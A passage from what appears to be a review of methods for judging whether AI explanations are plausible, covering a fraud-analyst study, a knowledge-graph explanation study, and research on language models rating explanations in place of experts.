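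The same analysts had taken part in an earlier study, which found that explanations made their decisions more accurate. In that study, half of the purchases were fraudulent, every mistake counted the same, and the analysts could not refer a case to anyone. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true rate of fraud, about 15 per cent, restored the option to refer a case, and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They estimated that approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs the retailer $300 in refunds, lost goods and further fraud, while blocking an honest one costs $80.

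The analysts judged 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. Three showed real explanations, each listing the six features that had most influenced the score. Another showed features the researchers had picked at random, and the last showed features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the final digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per purchase | Correct decisions |
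|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 77% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82% |
| With a real explanation | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s | 81–83% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 83% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81% |

The score made the analysts faster. Explanations did not significantly reduce the losses or improve accuracy, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision more often with a real explanation than with only the score.

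The last two rows matter most for plausibility. The analysts evidently noticed that something was wrong with these explanations, since they reported less confidence than with the real ones and rated the quality of the information much lower, even lower than with no explanation. Yet their decisions were about as good as before. Their ratings clearly distinguished a sensible explanation from one based on the seconds of a timestamp, which their decisions alone could not have done.

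The order of the conditions may have contributed. The analysts saw the random and irrelevant features last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then. With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions.

### Why better decisions would not have been enough

Even if the analysts had lost less money with explanations, this would not have shown that the explanations were plausible. Part of the improvement might have come from the risk score, so one group has to see the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of five anaesthetists for leaving out this comparison. An explanation, whatever its content, may also help by making people slow down and look at the case again.

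An explanation that agrees perfectly with what experts know may not change their decisions. For example, an analyst who reads that a purchase is risky because the billing and delivery addresses are in different countries has probably already noticed that. *Evaluating Explainability* therefore treats plausibility and usefulness as separate properties that need separate tests.

Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion*, disagree and recommend the accuracy of people's decisions as a measure of plausibility. Their model predicts missing facts, such as that Angela is Marco's sister. One kind of explanation lists the facts that most influenced the prediction, which may concern other families. The other links the two people, for example by stating that both are children of Pierre. When 23 colleagues judged whether such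 predictions were true, they were right 35 per cent of the time with the scattered facts and 83 per cent with the linked ones. ("Not sure" counted as wrong.)

The linked explanation is certainly the more sensible one, but it also comes close to proving the prediction. Anyone who knows that Angela and Marco have the same father can work out that she is his sister without thinking about the model. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the explanation contained useful facts, not that people found it a believable account of the prediction. People's answers about whether each explanation was helpful are better evidence of that, and the linked explanations did well on that question too.

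Di Mauro and colleagues support Pinto and Paquette on feature labels. They point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is meaningful if the things it mentions appear only as numbers. They found only two public datasets that met their requirements.

Researchers could learn about plausibility from real work by giving experts some deliberately absurd explanations and recording who objects. The fraud study came close to this with its irrelevant features, which the analysts noticed. Swamy and colleagues also came close with a falsified explanation, which many of the educators did not notice.

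### Language models as substitute judges

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers use a language model instead. Its training text includes much about medicine, law and education, and it can rate thousands of explanations in an afternoon. It might well rate the asthma rule as implausible. Researchers still need a way to check that its ratings resemble an expert's.

One use of a language model is to take a simulation test in place of a participant. *ConSim* (2025) does this with concept-based explanations and says that such tests approximate studies with people but do not replace them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* compared 14 language models with the results of five human studies and found that agreement depended on the model and the task. These comparisons test whether a language model ranks explanations in the same order as participants' results do. A model that passed could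 still be a poor judge of plausibility, for the same reason that a participant's score is a poor measure of it.

Other researchers ask for a judgment of the explanation itself. In one experiment in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a small language model was told that it was an expert in explainable AI and criminal justice, and then rated plausibility. The researchers converted these ratings into "low-quality" and "high-quality" labels using the same cut-off as in their study with people. The two sets of labels are therefore comparable in form, but telling a model that it is an expert does not give it expertise.

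It also matters which people a language model is compared with. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compared language models with 38 people recruited through social media and email, mostly researchers and students. A model that agreed with them perfectly would have the judgement of a well-educated layperson. *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that earlier studies found moderate to strong correlations between the ratings of language models and people, but that the results depend on the wording of the instructions and the choice of model.

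Comparisons with experts have been less encouraging. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) concerns models that predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, whose predictions are explained by passages from the case. On 30 documents, most of the language models reached what researchers usually call fair agreement with a legal expert, between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance. Even these estimates are uncertain because there were so few documents. The language models also disagreed with each other often about the same document.

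The four clinicians compared 50 pairs of explanations of patient episodes to check a language model's judgments of the same pairs. The model's average agreement with them was −0.03 for reasoning, −0.01 for ease of action and 0.08 for faithfulness. The clinicians hardly agreed with each other either, so random answers would have matched theirs about as well as the model's did. Because they disagreed so much, their answers can't be used to check whether the model can substitute for experts on these questions.

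*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why an AI system had denied a request. It had a better standard to check them against, because the researchers could calculate exactly whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved. Three language models each rated 2,800 explanations.

When asked whether the reasons were correct, the language models rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated a valid explanation higher than an invalid one only 56 to 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model rated the valid explanation higher 97 per cent of the time and the second did so 92 per cent of the time, but the third did so only 67 per cent of the time.

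The first question is closer to plausibility than the second, and the language models approved almost everything. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models' output tends to look coherent and plausible even when it is wrong, so a model's written justification for a rating offers little reassurance. The researchers could identify the good question and the good judges only because they had the right answers. For plausibility, the nearest thing to a right answer is the opinion of people who know the subject, so researchers still have to ask them.
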